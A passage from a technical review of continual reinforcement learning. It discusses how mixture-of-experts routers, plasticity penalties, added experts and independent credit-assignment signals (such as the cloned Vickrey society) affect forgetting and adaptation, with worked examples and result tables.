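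Willi, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Experts in a Mixture of RL settings*, used this layer in reinforcement learning, with the whole state as a single token. The sum in D then has only one term, so every entry of D is 1 and every expert receives the whole state. C becomes an ordinary soft gate with no entry exactly zero, so an update for any game can change every expert.

### A change of task without notice

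Suppose a robot with a top-1 router has practised on a door, and from now on is given only boxes. The network receives no signal that the task has changed. The router scores the first image of a box with weights it learned from images of doors, and one of two things can happen.

If the door expert gets the highest score, it receives the updates for lifting boxes and loses the door skill, so the forgetting occurs in the expert rather than the router. If another expert gets the highest score, the door expert stays intact, but the router keeps changing with no doors present to correct its scores for them. When the door returns, the router may select the box expert. With a soft router, both kinds of damage happen together.

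When an agent loses a skill, the cause may be a change in the router or in the expert. A researcher can find out which by selecting the old expert by hand, or by restoring the old router, and testing the agent again. If the skill comes back, the loss came only from changes to the router.

### Three games played in sequence, twice

Willi and colleagues trained agents with PPO on simplified versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Asterix, then on the same three games again, with ten million steps each time. Observations in Asterix differ a lot from those in the other two games, which resemble each other. Each mixture had three experts, and each result averages ten runs.

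The experts replaced the penultimate layer, the last layer or all three layers of the network, or each expert was a complete network. The researchers combined these placements with a soft router, a top-1 router and a fixed router, which works as a perfect task label because it always sends a given game to the same expert. The table gives average normalised scores over the six stages of training. The monolithic network scored 0.46.

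| Placement of the experts | Fixed router | Soft router | Top-1 router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network per expert | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| All three layers | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Penultimate layer | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Last layer | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Willi and colleagues write that all four placements beat the monolithic network when the router was fixed, but in their appendix the last-layer version has a lower average than the monolithic network. That version scored 0.95 on Space Invaders the first time and 0.19 the second time, although the router sent the game to the same expert both times. The layers below the expert had changed in between, so protecting the expert was not enough to preserve performance.

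Complete networks as experts give the cleanest comparison of routers, because the games then share no layers. The scores by stage were as follows.

| Stage | Monolithic | Fixed router | Soft router | Top-1 router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, first time | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Breakout, first time | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Asterix, first time | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
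| Space Invaders, second time | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Breakout, second time | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Asterix, second time | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

The learning curves show retention more directly than these scores. With the fixed router, the agent kept its earlier policies and could continue from them when a game returned. With the soft router, the agent scored almost zero at the start of its second round of Asterix. Willi and colleagues take the agent's higher score by the end of that round as a sign that it had kept something. This is weak evidence, because the monolithic network also improved, from 0.35 to 0.51.

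The fixed router trains a separate network for each game, so it retains skills for the same reason as the saved copies in Malagón and colleagues' experiments. Its result doesn't show that an agent can find the right module by itself. The mixtures also have about three times as many parameters as the monolithic network, which may explain part of the soft router's lead of 0.07.

The soft router did much better when the agent trained on all three games together, switching to the next game after each update. It averaged 0.72, compared with 0.70 for the fixed router, 0.63 for the monolithic network and 0.55 for the top-1 router. The soft router can therefore learn a good division of labour when all the games keep appearing, and its weakness in the sequence comes from training on only one game for long stretches.

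Specialisation contributed little to the soft router's success in this setting. When the researchers added a loss term that made the router use the experts more evenly, the experts specialised less but the scores hardly changed.

### The task label and the order of the games

When Willi and colleagues gave the soft router the task label as an extra input, the average score fell from 0.53 to 0.47. (One appendix table reverses these two numbers, but another table and the main text agree on the fall.) Most of the difference comes from the second round of Space Invaders, where the score dropped from 0.81 ± 0.13 to 0.51 ± 0.16, so the harm is uncertain. The result shows that a label doesn't protect old skills by itself. A soft router can receive the label and still blend all the experts, whereas the fixed router uses the label to select one expert and set the gates of the other two to exactly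 zero.

The researchers also tried to detect the change of game from the network's gradients. The gradients of successive updates are usually similar, but the similarity drops abruptly when the game changes. Giving this measure to the router did not change the average. Another version switched experts whenever the similarity fell below a threshold, but the right threshold depended on the network, and in one run the agent switched twice during the first game.

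The order of the games mattered more. With Asterix first, then Breakout and Space Invaders, the averages were 0.69 for the fixed router, 0.40 for the soft router, 0.37 for the monolithic network and 0.20 for the top-1 router. All agents except the one with the fixed router scored 0.01 on Breakout both times. They retained some of their skill at Asterix, which none of the learned routers had managed when Asterix came last. Willi and colleagues suggest that the agents overfitted to the unusual images of Asterix, which preserved that skill but made the other games harder to learn. The soft router's lead over the monolithic network nearly disappeared in this order, so a test with only one order could have led to a different conclusion about the soft router.

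### How a router forgets while its experts stay intact

Willi and colleagues did not test old experts with a restored router, so their results don't show how much of the forgetting occurred in the router. Several supervised experiments more clearly separate forgetting in the router from forgetting in the experts.

*Scene-Adaptive Continual Learning for CSI-based Human Activity Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes the simplest case, a system that recognises human activities from wireless signals. For each new location, the system trains a new expert, freezes it, and then trains the router. Because all the new examples belong to the new expert, a router trained only on them can lower its loss by selecting that expert for every input. The older experts would then be useless even though they had not changed. To counter this, the system mixes a small store of examples from earlier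 locations into the router's training data.

*SAME* (2026) measures the effect in a supervised model that processes images and text. With the experts and the internal representations for the first task frozen, later changes to the router lowered accuracy on that task by up to 2.1%. This is direct evidence that changes to the router alone can cause forgetting, but the loss is small. The damage can be greater when the router and the experts both keep learning. *PASs-MoE* (Hou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the two drift together in such models, so the early match between inputs and experts gradually becomes less distinct.

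Adding an expert can also disrupt the routing of old inputs. Suppose a top-2 router gives an old input scores of 2 for expert A and 1 for expert B, so that their gates are 0.73 and 0.27. If a new expert scores 1.5 on the same input, it displaces B, and the gates become 0.62 for A and 0.38 for the new expert. The output changes even though A, B and their scores are the same. According to *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), most earlier methods focused on building experts and largely left this problem unsolved. Its method, for image classification, keeps the routing of old classes stable while the router learns new ones.

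In *PERA*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a switch to avoid the problem. Their simulated humanoid robot has a pretrained policy with nine experts. One is always active, and the router selects two of the other eight for each input. To add a new skill, such as a dive roll, they freeze the policy and train only a new expert and its routing score, either with PPO or by imitating a teacher. These additions increase the policy's size by about 1%.

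With the new expert switched off, the robot still completed all 126 of its original motions, which the design guarantees because the remaining computation is exactly the old one. But someone has to set the switch, so it acts as a task label. Switching the new expert on also raised the share of complete performances from 59% to 72% on eight dances it had not trained on.

### Replacing the router with an auction

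If the router's parameters forget, an agent could choose experts by a rule that has no parameters. Vyas (2025), in *MoB*, short for Mixture of Bidders, uses an auction. For each batch of training data, every expert i submits a bid

b_i = α × (its loss on the batch) + β × (its forgetting cost)

and the expert with the lowest bid trains on the batch. The forgetting cost adds up how important each of the expert's weights is for what it has already learned. The winner also trains with an EWC penalty on changes to those weights.

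Suppose α and β are 1. Expert A has learned to recognise the digits 0 and 1 and has a forgetting cost of 0.5, while expert B is untrained and has none. On more images of 0 and 1, A has a loss of 0.1 and bids 0.6, while B has a loss of 2.3 and bids 2.3, so A wins. On images of 2 and 3, A has a loss of 5 and bids 5.5, so B wins. The forgetting cost doesn't depend on the batch, so it raises an experienced expert's bid equally for familiar and unfamiliar data.

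Vyas tested the method on handwritten digits, in five supervised tasks with two digits each. There were four experts and five runs.

| Method | Average accuracy at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Bidders | 88.8% | 0.12 |
| Experts chosen at random | 46.2% | 0.12 |
| Monolithic network with EWC | 28.0% | 0.86 |
| Monolithic network without protection | 19.8% | 1.00 |
| Mixture with a learned router | 19.5% | 0.99 |

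An accuracy of about 20% means a network has kept only the last of the five tasks. Vyas concludes that the learned router forgot and made the knowledge in its experts inaccessible. The result fits this explanation, but the experts may have forgotten too. If the router sent every task to the same expert, that expert would forget each task as it learned the next. Selecting the old experts by hand would have shown whether they could still do the earlier tasks. The auction's advantage over random choice is better evidence that the choice of expert matters.

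The method in effect chooses the expert with the lowest estimated cost. The paper presents this as a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-lowest bid, so bidders have no reason to misstate their costs. That incentive is irrelevant here because the program calculates every bid from the formula, and the payment doesn't affect training.

A larger difficulty is that each bid includes a loss, which can't be computed without the correct answer. The answer isn't available at test time, and Vyas doesn't explain how the system then selects an expert. The same problem would arise in reinforcement learning. A robot at a door, for example, has to choose an expert before it acts, and it learns how well the expert did only from the rewards that follow.

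### When a router should stop learning

In *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) prove, for a simple supervised case, that a router must eventually stop learning. In each round, one of N linear regression problems arrives at random, and a top-1 router sends it to one of M experts. That expert fits the new data exactly while changing its weights as little as possible, and the other experts stay the same.

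Two terms in the router's loss affect its parameters. The first is smaller when the router picks experts that hardly have to change, which encourages each expert to specialise. The second is smaller when the router uses all experts equally. The experts have specialised after roughly M/η rounds, where η is the router's learning rate. If there are more experts than tasks, the experts then stop changing and the first term falls to zero. After that, only the second term changes the router, and it gradually removes the score differences that separate one expert's tasks from another's.

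The theory gives the timing in terms of σ₀, a small number that describes how much the tasks vary:

- By round M / (η σ₀^0.25), the scores of experts for different tasks are clearly apart, by about σ₀^0.75.
- By round M / (η σ₀^0.75), all scores are within about σ₀^1.75 of each other, and the router selects wrong experts.

For example, with ten experts, σ₀ = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, the experts specialise after about 1,000 rounds. Their scores are well separated by round 10,000 and have merged by round 1,000,000, so router updates should stop between those two rounds. Li and colleagues use a stopping rule with a preset threshold, which needs no other knowledge of σ₀ during training. After the first M/η rounds, the algorithm checks how close each expert's score is to the selected expert's. It permanently stops updating the router once every expert's score has come within the threshold at least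 once.

With this rule, average forgetting shrinks towards zero as training continues. If there are fewer experts than tasks, each expert serves a group of similar tasks, and a little forgetting remains because the tasks in a group still differ. Adding more experts than necessary doesn't help, because experts take longer to specialise when there are more of them. In simulations with six tasks in three groups, forgetting and error fell almost to zero when the router stopped learning, but fluctuated widely when it continued. Results from an image classification test were consistent with this.

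The result depends on two assumptions that a robot might not satisfy. The first is that each data set contains a feature that identifies its task, so a router can in principle always choose correctly. The second is that the tasks keep returning at random, so the router trains on all of them many times before it stops learning. If the robot first meets boxes after that point, the router can't reliably send them to a suitable expert. The theory therefore supports freezing a router that has already trained on the full range of tasks, but it doesn't show how to extend a frozen router to new ones.

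Large language models come closer to this situation, because a router has usually seen very varied text before training by reward begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that when the router kept learning from reward, the share of experts that received less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps. When the developers restored the router's original parameters and changed nothing else, the load became balanced again, which shows that the router had caused the change. They now freeze the router during this training. But the model's benchmark scores were the same with the drifted router as with the restored one, so a router can drift a long way without any measured loss of skill.

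### Attention and the router's input

A router can also cause forgetting without changing, if its input doesn't allow it to separate the tasks. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the forgetting in these models to this problem. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different tokens. Each layer has several heads that pick up different features, such as the subject of a text or the position of a word. The layer combines the heads' outputs into one vector, which the router has to use to select experts.

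Chen and colleagues call each combination of features a composition. They found that tokens with the same composition produce similar gradients, while the gradients of different compositions point in almost unrelated directions. If many compositions go to the same expert, an update for one is therefore unlikely to suit the others. They measure the mixing on a route, meaning the tokens that the router sends to the same destination, as

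N_eff = 1 / Σ_c p(c)²

where p(c) is the share of old-task tokens on the route that have composition c. If all have the same composition, N_eff is 1. If two compositions have equal shares, it is 2, and with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 1.22. Routes with a higher N_eff lost more on old tasks after training on new ones.

Their remedy, MH-MoE, cuts the vector into slices that correspond to the heads and gives each slice its own router and experts. They trained it on eight supervised language tasks in sequence, including summarising meetings and answering science questions. They compared it with LoRAMoE, a mixture of experts with a single router per layer.

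| Model | Average loss on earlier tasks | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, LoRAMoE with 4 experts | 11.2 points | 37.8 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, LoRAMoE with 26 experts | 9.3 points | 43.1 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, MH-MoE | 4.5 points | 46.7 |
| 8 billion parameters, LoRAMoE with 4 experts | 5.5 points | 55.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, MH-MoE | 5.1 points | 56.9 |

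The version with 26 experts is the best control. It selects five at a time, which allows 65,780 combinations, compared with 65,536 for MH-MoE, and it has about the same number of parameters. MH-MoE still forgot about half as much, so the separate slices themselves seem to help. In the larger model, however, the difference in forgetting almost vanished.

Chen and colleagues froze the pretrained model, including its attention layers, and trained only the experts and routers. The forgetting therefore arose from what the attention layers pass to the router, although the paper's title could suggest that training overwrites those layers. An agent that trains its attention layers or image encoder would have another source of forgetting, because the router's input for an old task would also change. The same reasoning could apply to a robot whose encoder combines the object, the lighting and the arm's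 position into one vector, but these experiments did not test reinforcement learning.

### Dormant neurons

An agent with a learned router can also lose plasticity. A common sign is a rising share of dormant neurons, which are almost inactive for all inputs. Willi and colleagues measured this share during the sequence of games. In the monolithic network, it rose from 21% in the first stage to 79% in the last. The averages over all six stages were 62% for the monolithic network, 39% with the top-1 router, 25% with the soft router and 17% with the fixed router.

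The mixtures therefore kept more of their neurons active, but this did not guarantee better learning. The top-1 router had far fewer dormant neurons than the monolithic network but still scored lower. Most of the improvement in score came from experts in the policy network. Averaged over the six stages, agents scored 0.47 with no experts, 0.49 with experts only in the critic, 0.55 with experts only in the policy, and 0.57 with experts in both.

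### Effective rank and the SPHERE penalty

Luo and colleagues measure plasticity from the matrix K, which describes how an update for each input changes the output for every other. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of changes in the outputs, and its eigenvalue λ gives the speed at which training can produce that pattern. If an eigenvalue is zero, a gradient step cannot change the outputs in that pattern at all. To express how many patterns remain available, Luo and colleagues divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them, which gives shares p_j, and compute the effective rank:

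effective rank = exp(−Σ_j p_j log p_j)

Four equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 4. If one has a share of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the effective rank is about 1.18, so the network can learn quickly in only one way. Effective rank is also related to interference. It would be as high as possible if every input affected only its own output, and all to the same extent. Such a network would have no interference, but it also couldn't generalise.

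The effective rank fell in a monolithic network and in three kinds of mixture as they trained on a sequence of tasks. All four also succeeded less often than agents that started each task with new weights. Hard gating by itself therefore did not preserve plasticity.

K is too expensive to compute at every update, so the SPHERE penalty acts on a smaller matrix. For each input, the method lists the features in the last hidden layer of every expert in the policy, multiplied by the expert's gate. A is the matrix of average products between these m features. The penalty is

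‖A − (tr(A) / m) I‖²

where tr(A) is the sum of the diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix and the double bars mean that one squares all the entries and adds them up. PPO then minimises its usual loss plus a multiple of this penalty.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have average squares of 3 and 1. Their mean is 2, so the penalty is (3 − 2)² + (1 − 2)² = 2. It would be zero if both squares were 2. An average product of 0.5 between the features would add 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. The penalty is therefore lowest when features are equally strong and uncorrelated, including features in different experts. The argument that reducing the penalty raises the effective rank of K relies on approximations, such as treating the layers as independent. At one checkpoint, the effective ranks of A and K had a correlation of 0.85 across batches.

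Luo and colleagues tested SPHERE on ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and five tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots, with five runs per method. SPHERE's average success over the task sequences was higher than that of the same top-2 mixture without the penalty, by 133% on MetaWorld and 50% on HumanoidBench. The HumanoidBench success rate rose from 0.36 ± 0.08 to 0.54 ± 0.12 (± standard deviation). SPHERE also did better than four other methods for preserving plasticity.

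| Version on HumanoidBench | Average success |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.36 |
| SPHERE | 0.54 |
| Penalty on all hidden expert layers | 0.42 |
| Separate penalty for each expert | 0.40 |
| Penalty on gradients instead of features | 0.43 |

The low score with separate penalties suggests that much of the gain comes from discouraging experts from learning the same features. SPHERE also raised success by 36% when agents learned each HumanoidBench task separately, so part of its benefit does not depend on changing tasks. The experiments measure the ability to learn but do not separately measure forgetting. A penalty that keeps the experts easy to change could make old skills easier to overwrite.

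### Adding experts during training

Another way to restore plasticity is to add new experts, whose weights have not adapted to earlier data. Kim (2025), in *Dynamic Mixture of Experts Against Severe Distribution Shifts*, tested this without task labels and deliberately did not address forgetting.

In the first test, which was supervised, Kim divided a set of images into ten parts and added one part to the training data every 50,000 steps, keeping the earlier ones. A network of fixed size started with the best training accuracy but steadily lost its ability to fit the data. Mixtures that started with two or four small experts, and gained as many with each new part, kept their initial accuracy almost to the end. Accuracy declined for a mixture that started with a single large expert and added one at a time, and for three other ways of enlarging a network, including a version of progressive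 networks. All the methods had similar numbers of active parameters by the end.

The second test used PPO in Craftax, an open-world game whose stages have different images and tasks. The agent trained for a billion steps, and halfway through, each of its three mixture layers grew from one expert to two. It did better than an agent that kept a single expert, and better than two agents that had the full capacity from the start, one with two experts and one without a mixture. Kim suggests that those two agents wasted some of their capacity on fitting the early stages too closely.

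In one episode, the router of a critic layer switched from the old expert to the new one as soon as the agent entered the dungeon, the game's second stage. Kim did not see this division in the other agents. The switch shows that a router can respond to a change in the input without a label, at least when the images change so visibly.

The Craftax results come from only three runs. They also don't separate the router's contribution from that of the new weights, because no comparison agent received new weights without a router. Each episode starts again from the first stage, so the agent kept practising the early stages and the old expert never went unused for long.

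## Independent feedback for separate decisions

Gates, masks and frozen modules restrict which parameters an update can change, but not how the agent calculates the update. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent can correct one decision without disturbing others only if the decisions have both separate parameters and independent learning signals. In their example, one cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps the burrito. If the meat makes customers ill, their complaints should change only what the second cook does.

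Each module in this argument scores one action, such as pushing, so it is much smaller than a skill such as opening a door. A fixed rule selects an action from the modules' scores. The score is the action's probability in a policy network and its estimated value, Q(s, a), in a value-based method.

### Algorithmic independence

The paper defines independence through the length of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The information that two strings have in common is

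I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

where K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that produces both. The strings are algorithmically independent if this difference is zero, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the strings. For example, the records of a million tosses of one coin and a million tosses of another are almost certainly independent. If the second record is instead a copy of the first with heads and tails exchanged, a short instruction turns one into the other, and they have nearly all their information in common. Unlike statistical independence, this definition applies to individual objects, such as the weights of two particular networks.

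Let x be the record of an episode, f the modules before the update, and δ₁ to δ_T the learning signals for the episode's T steps. Chang and colleagues require that

I(δ₁, …, δ_T | x, f) = 0

again up to a constant. In other words, once the episode and the old modules are known, one signal must not help to describe another. They prove that modules stay independent from one update to the next if and only if they start out independent and the signals meet this requirement. Separate networks with random starting weights satisfy the first condition but don't guarantee the second.

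### The modularity criterion

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can measure directly whether an algorithm meets the requirement. Chang and colleagues replace the measurement with a check of the algorithm's causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to everything that the program calculates from it. One carries out the check as follows:

1. Draw the forward computation, with the modules, their scores, and the states, actions and rewards of the episode.
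2. Add the calculation of the learning signals, including all intermediate quantities.
3. Mark the episode and the old modules as given.
4. Look for an unmarked intermediate quantity that feeds into the signals for two different decisions.

If such a quantity exists, the algorithm fails the modularity criterion. Formally, the criterion requires the given quantities to "d-separate" every pair of signals, which means blocking every path between the two signals in the graph. Programmers can apply the criterion before any training because they know how their algorithm calculates its updates.

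### Why policy gradients fail

A policy network usually produces a score called a logit for each action, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which involves dividing by a sum over all the actions. This sum enters every action's learning signal, so all policy gradient methods fail the criterion.

The effect is easy to calculate. The advantage A measures how much better or worse an action turned out than the policy's average. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gives the change in each logit after one action, for a step size η:

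- chosen action: η (1 − P) A
- every other action: −η P A

where P is the probability of the action whose logit changes. Suppose the robot pushes, pulls or lifts with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It pushes, and the advantage is −1. The logits then change in proportion to −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. The robot has learned only that pushing went badly, but the update also raises the logits for pulling and lifting. It raises the logit for pulling twice as much, simply because pulling was already twice as likely.

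Giving each action its own network doesn't remove this link. The networks for pulling and lifting have separate weights, but both still receive a nonzero gradient when the robot pushes.

The link is weaker on average than in a single update. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves that the average change in each logit, over the actions the policy might take, is proportional to that action's own probability times its advantage. Suppose the advantages are −1 for pushing, 3.5 for pulling and 0 for lifting. If pushing happens 70% of the time and raises the logit for lifting by 0.1, while pulling happens 20% of the time and lowers it by 0.35, the average change for lifting is zero. The individual changes still affect an agent that learns from a few episodes, and each advantage is still relative to an average over all actions.

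### One-step and multi-step learning

One-step temporal-difference learning changes only the value of the chosen action. Suppose the robot estimates returns of 0.7 for pushing, 0.2 for pulling and 0.1 for lifting. It pushes, receives no reward, and the episode ends. The error is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, so with a step size of 0.5 the estimate for pushing falls to 0.35. A second failure lowers it to 0.175, so pulling, still at 0.2, now has the highest estimate.

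If the episode continues, the target also includes the highest estimate in the next state. This estimate is an intermediate quantity, but normally only one step of the episode uses it, so one-step methods meet the criterion.

Multi-step methods fail because they add up rewards or errors over several steps, so the signals for different steps include some of the same rewards or errors. Suppose the robot grips a box, carries it and places it on a shelf. The estimated return is 1 at each step, and there is no discounting. If the shelf has moved and placing the box earns nothing, a method that uses the full return calculates an error of −1 for all three actions, although gripping and carrying went well. With one-step learning, the errors are 0, 0 and −1.

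The earlier actions are unaffected only during that one update. If the estimate for placing the box falls to 0.5 and no other action at the shelf has a higher estimate, carrying gets an error of −0.5 in the next episode. The criterion doesn't count this effect because it takes the modules before each update as given. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that modules become dependent over many updates.

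Cycles are also an exception. If two steps of an episode lead into the same state, both use the highest estimate for that state, so their signals are no longer independent. Chang and colleagues set this case aside as atypical, but in their experiments an agent that tries a wrong door stays in the same room, so two wrong attempts in a row form a cycle. Their guarantee therefore covers the best route but little of the exploration that leads to it.

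Finally, the modules must not share weights. This rules out the deep Q-network (DQN), in which one network estimates the values of all actions. The table compares common methods for episodes without cycles. SARSA is a one-step method that uses the value of the action the agent takes next.

| Method | Passes the criterion | Separate parameters for each action |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with one policy network | No | No |
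| PPO with a separate network per action | No | Yes |
| DQN | Yes | No |
| Q-learning or SARSA with a table | Yes | Yes |
| Cloned Vickrey society | Yes | Yes |

Chang and colleagues knew of only one published neural-network method with both properties, the cloned Vickrey society. They note that a one-step method with a separate value network for each action would also have them.

### The cloned Vickrey society

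Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced this method a year earlier. It selects actions by auction. In each state, every module outputs a number, its bid, and the module with the highest bid acts. The winner pays the second-highest bid, as in a Vickrey auction. It receives the reward for that step plus the discounted highest bid in the next state. Its utility is

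U = r + γ max_k b_k(s′) − max_(j≠i) b_j(s)

where i is the winning module. All other modules have a utility of zero.

Under this rule, a module does best by bidding exactly what winning is worth. Suppose winning brings in 0.9 and the highest competing bid is 0.6. Any bid above 0.6 wins and nets 0.3, and a bid below 0.6 earns nothing. If the competing bid is 1.0, winning loses 0.1. A bid of 0.9 gives the best result in both cases. Since the amount winning brings in includes the next state's highest bid, the correct bid is the Q-value of the module's action.

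With only one module per action, the auction can settle on a bad outcome. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one module and 2 to another, but they bid 100 and 0. The first module wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is 0. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither gains by changing its bid, and the agent keeps taking the worse action. The society therefore contains two copies of every module. When both copies bid the true value, the second-highest bid equals the highest, and the winner pays what it bid. The winner's utility is then r + γ max b(s′) − b(s), which has the form of a temporal-difference error.

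Chang and colleagues prove that bidding the Q-values is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no module gains by changing its bid if the others keep theirs. They don't prove that training reaches this equilibrium. The proof was the main advance over earlier designs, which *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) traces back to John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which rules bid to act and the winners paid the previous winners.

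The implementation is less strict than the theory, in which an action that the agent didn't take receives no update. Each module is a small network that outputs a probability distribution over bids, and PPO trains it to increase its immediate utility. No softmax connects the modules, but in the 2020 algorithm the losing modules also store their utility of zero and train on it. PPO compares the utility with a learned baseline, so a losing module's bids can change whenever its baseline isn't zero.

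The 2020 paper includes an early test of transfer in a two-room maze. The modules controlled three pretrained skills: opening a red door, reaching a green goal and reaching a blue goal. When Chang and colleagues moved the reward from the green goal to the blue one, the society adapted much faster than a monolithic policy that chose among the same skills. Fewer of its weights changed, and they changed less. This fits the idea that the reward changed mainly the parts responsible, but the curves average only three runs.

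### Nine transfer tasks

The 2021 experiments resemble the sharper test of credit assignment suggested at the start, because they change one part of a problem and observe which decisions change. An agent moves through rooms by choosing the door that matches the key in each room. It receives a reward only at the end. The tasks have three topologies:

- In a **linear chain**, the correct sequence is A, B, C.
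- With a **common ancestor**, the same first decision leads to either of two second decisions.
- With a **common descendant**, either of two first decisions leads to the same second decision.

For each topology, Chang and colleagues trained agents on one task and then separately on three variants, each with a single decision changed. In one variant of the chain, the correct sequence became A, B, D. They compared the society with PPO and with a version of PPO that has a separate network for each action. Each agent trained for ten million steps before the change, with ten runs per method. They counted an agent as adapted once its return stayed within 0.01 of the optimum for 30 rounds of 4,096 steps.

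All three methods learned the original tasks at similar speeds, but the society adapted faster in all nine transfer tasks. The gap was largest when the last decision in the chain changed. In that case, PPO needed 13.9 times as much experience as the society, and PPO with separate networks needed 6.1 times as much.

The modules' outputs suggest why. While PPO with separate networks learned the new last decision, its first two decisions, which were already correct, got worse and then recovered. The society's bids changed more independently and quickly. This is the most direct evidence so far that confining feedback can improve credit assignment.

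The share of the gain that comes from independent signals is less certain. In the task with the largest gap, separate networks alone made PPO about 2.3 times faster (13.9 / 6.1), and the society was 6.1 times faster than that. But the society also differs from PPO in how it explores, how it selects actions and how far into the future each signal extends. The experiments didn't include one-step learning with a shared network, which would have tested independent signals without separate parameters. They also didn't include a simple one-step learner with a separate value network for each action, which would have shown whether the auction matters.

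The comparison also measures experience rather than computing time. Ten million steps took about three hours with either version of PPO and six with the society. If the society also took twice as long per step after the change of task, its 13.9-fold advantage in experience would be about sevenfold in computing time.

### The forgetting test

Chang and colleagues tested retention with two tasks. The correct sequence of actions is A, C in the first and B, D in the second. The tasks start in different states, and their middle states differ in a single bit, which identifies the task. The agents learned the first task, then the second, and then returned to the first.

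The society relearned the first task with less than a tenth of the experience that PPO needed. But PPO with separate networks relearned it about as fast as the society, although it had learned the second task about as slowly as ordinary PPO. Separate parameters therefore seem to explain most of the retention in this test, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Independent signals helped the agents learn the second task but made little difference when they relearned the first.

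The softmax kept sending gradients to the networks for A and C throughout the second task, but those gradients evidently did little lasting damage. However, the test measures how quickly an agent recovers, not how well it performs immediately on its return.

### How far the theory reaches

Each of these tasks requires two or three correct decisions in a row, and the agent observes a short list of zeros and ones. An agent that learns from camera images would need either a separate image encoder for every action, which would take a lot of computation, or a shared encoder, which breaks the requirement of separate parameters. The transfer tasks also suit the society because only one decision changes each time. If a new gripper changed how the robot should carry out every step, independent feedback would have little useful learning to protect.

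The theory holds only asymptotically. Its equations ignore constants, which is reasonable for ever longer strings but allows no definite conclusion about a particular network with a fixed number of weights. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that the criterion gives only a yes or no, so it cannot show whether a link between two signals is strong enough to matter.

The paper also makes inconsistent assumptions about the internal steps of the learning calculation. Its main lemma assumes that these steps are not short, fixed programs, while the appendix assumes that they are, because they consist of operations such as addition. If the appendix is right, a short program can calculate every learning signal from the episode and the old modules, so each signal adds almost no information once these are given. Even policy gradients would then meet the requirement that I = 0. The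 graph would still show where an algorithm mixes feedback from different decisions, but failing the check would no longer prove that the signals depend on each other in the paper's sense.

### Late rewards

Independent one-step feedback has a price when rewards come late. As *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) explains, each one-step update passes value back by a single step. Suppose the robot earns its first reward at the end of a forty-step episode and updates all its estimates once per episode, using the old estimates as targets. The reward then takes 40 episodes to affect the estimate for the first action. A multi-step target adds up the rewards of n steps before it uses an estimate:

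r_t + γ r_(t+1) + … + γ^(n−1) r_(t+n−1) + γⁿ V(s_(t+n))

With n = 8, the reward reaches the first action after five episodes.

One-step errors also accumulate, because each estimate depends on the next. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive an approximate rule for agents that learn from stored experience without discounting:

(error at the first step)² ≈ (H/n) L + (1 − 1/n)² H² Ā²

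H is the number of steps in the episode and L is the average squared error of the updates. Ā is the average advantage of the stored actions, which is negative if they were worse than those the agent would now choose. Suppose H = 100 and L = 0.01. One-step learning gives a typical error of 1 at the first step. Ten-step learning reduces this to 0.32 if the stored actions were as good as the agent's current choices (Ā = 0), but raises it to 1.83 if Ā = −0.02, because each target includes the consequences of worse actions. An agent that learns only from its current behaviour, as PPO does, avoids this bias, but its longer returns are noisier.

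Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested the effect on a "combination lock", in which one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, one-step learning deteriorated faster than 64-step learning. Xu and colleagues used a similar lock and replaced some stored actions with wrong ones. The 64-step version then failed. The wrong actions didn't affect the one-step version, but it still became much less accurate as the lock grew longer.

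Simulated robots show both problems. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) reports that one-step learning solved none of the five longest maze tasks in a benchmark called OGBench, while multi-step learning improved up to four steps and got worse beyond that. One-step learning can be enough for shorter tasks. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) compared targets of one, three and five steps for agents that act in text-based environments for at most 50 turns. The success rates were 92.5%, 92.1% and 91.8% in one environment and 49.3%, 48.7% and 48.2% in the other. These differences are small and come from a single run, but they show no benefit from longer targets.

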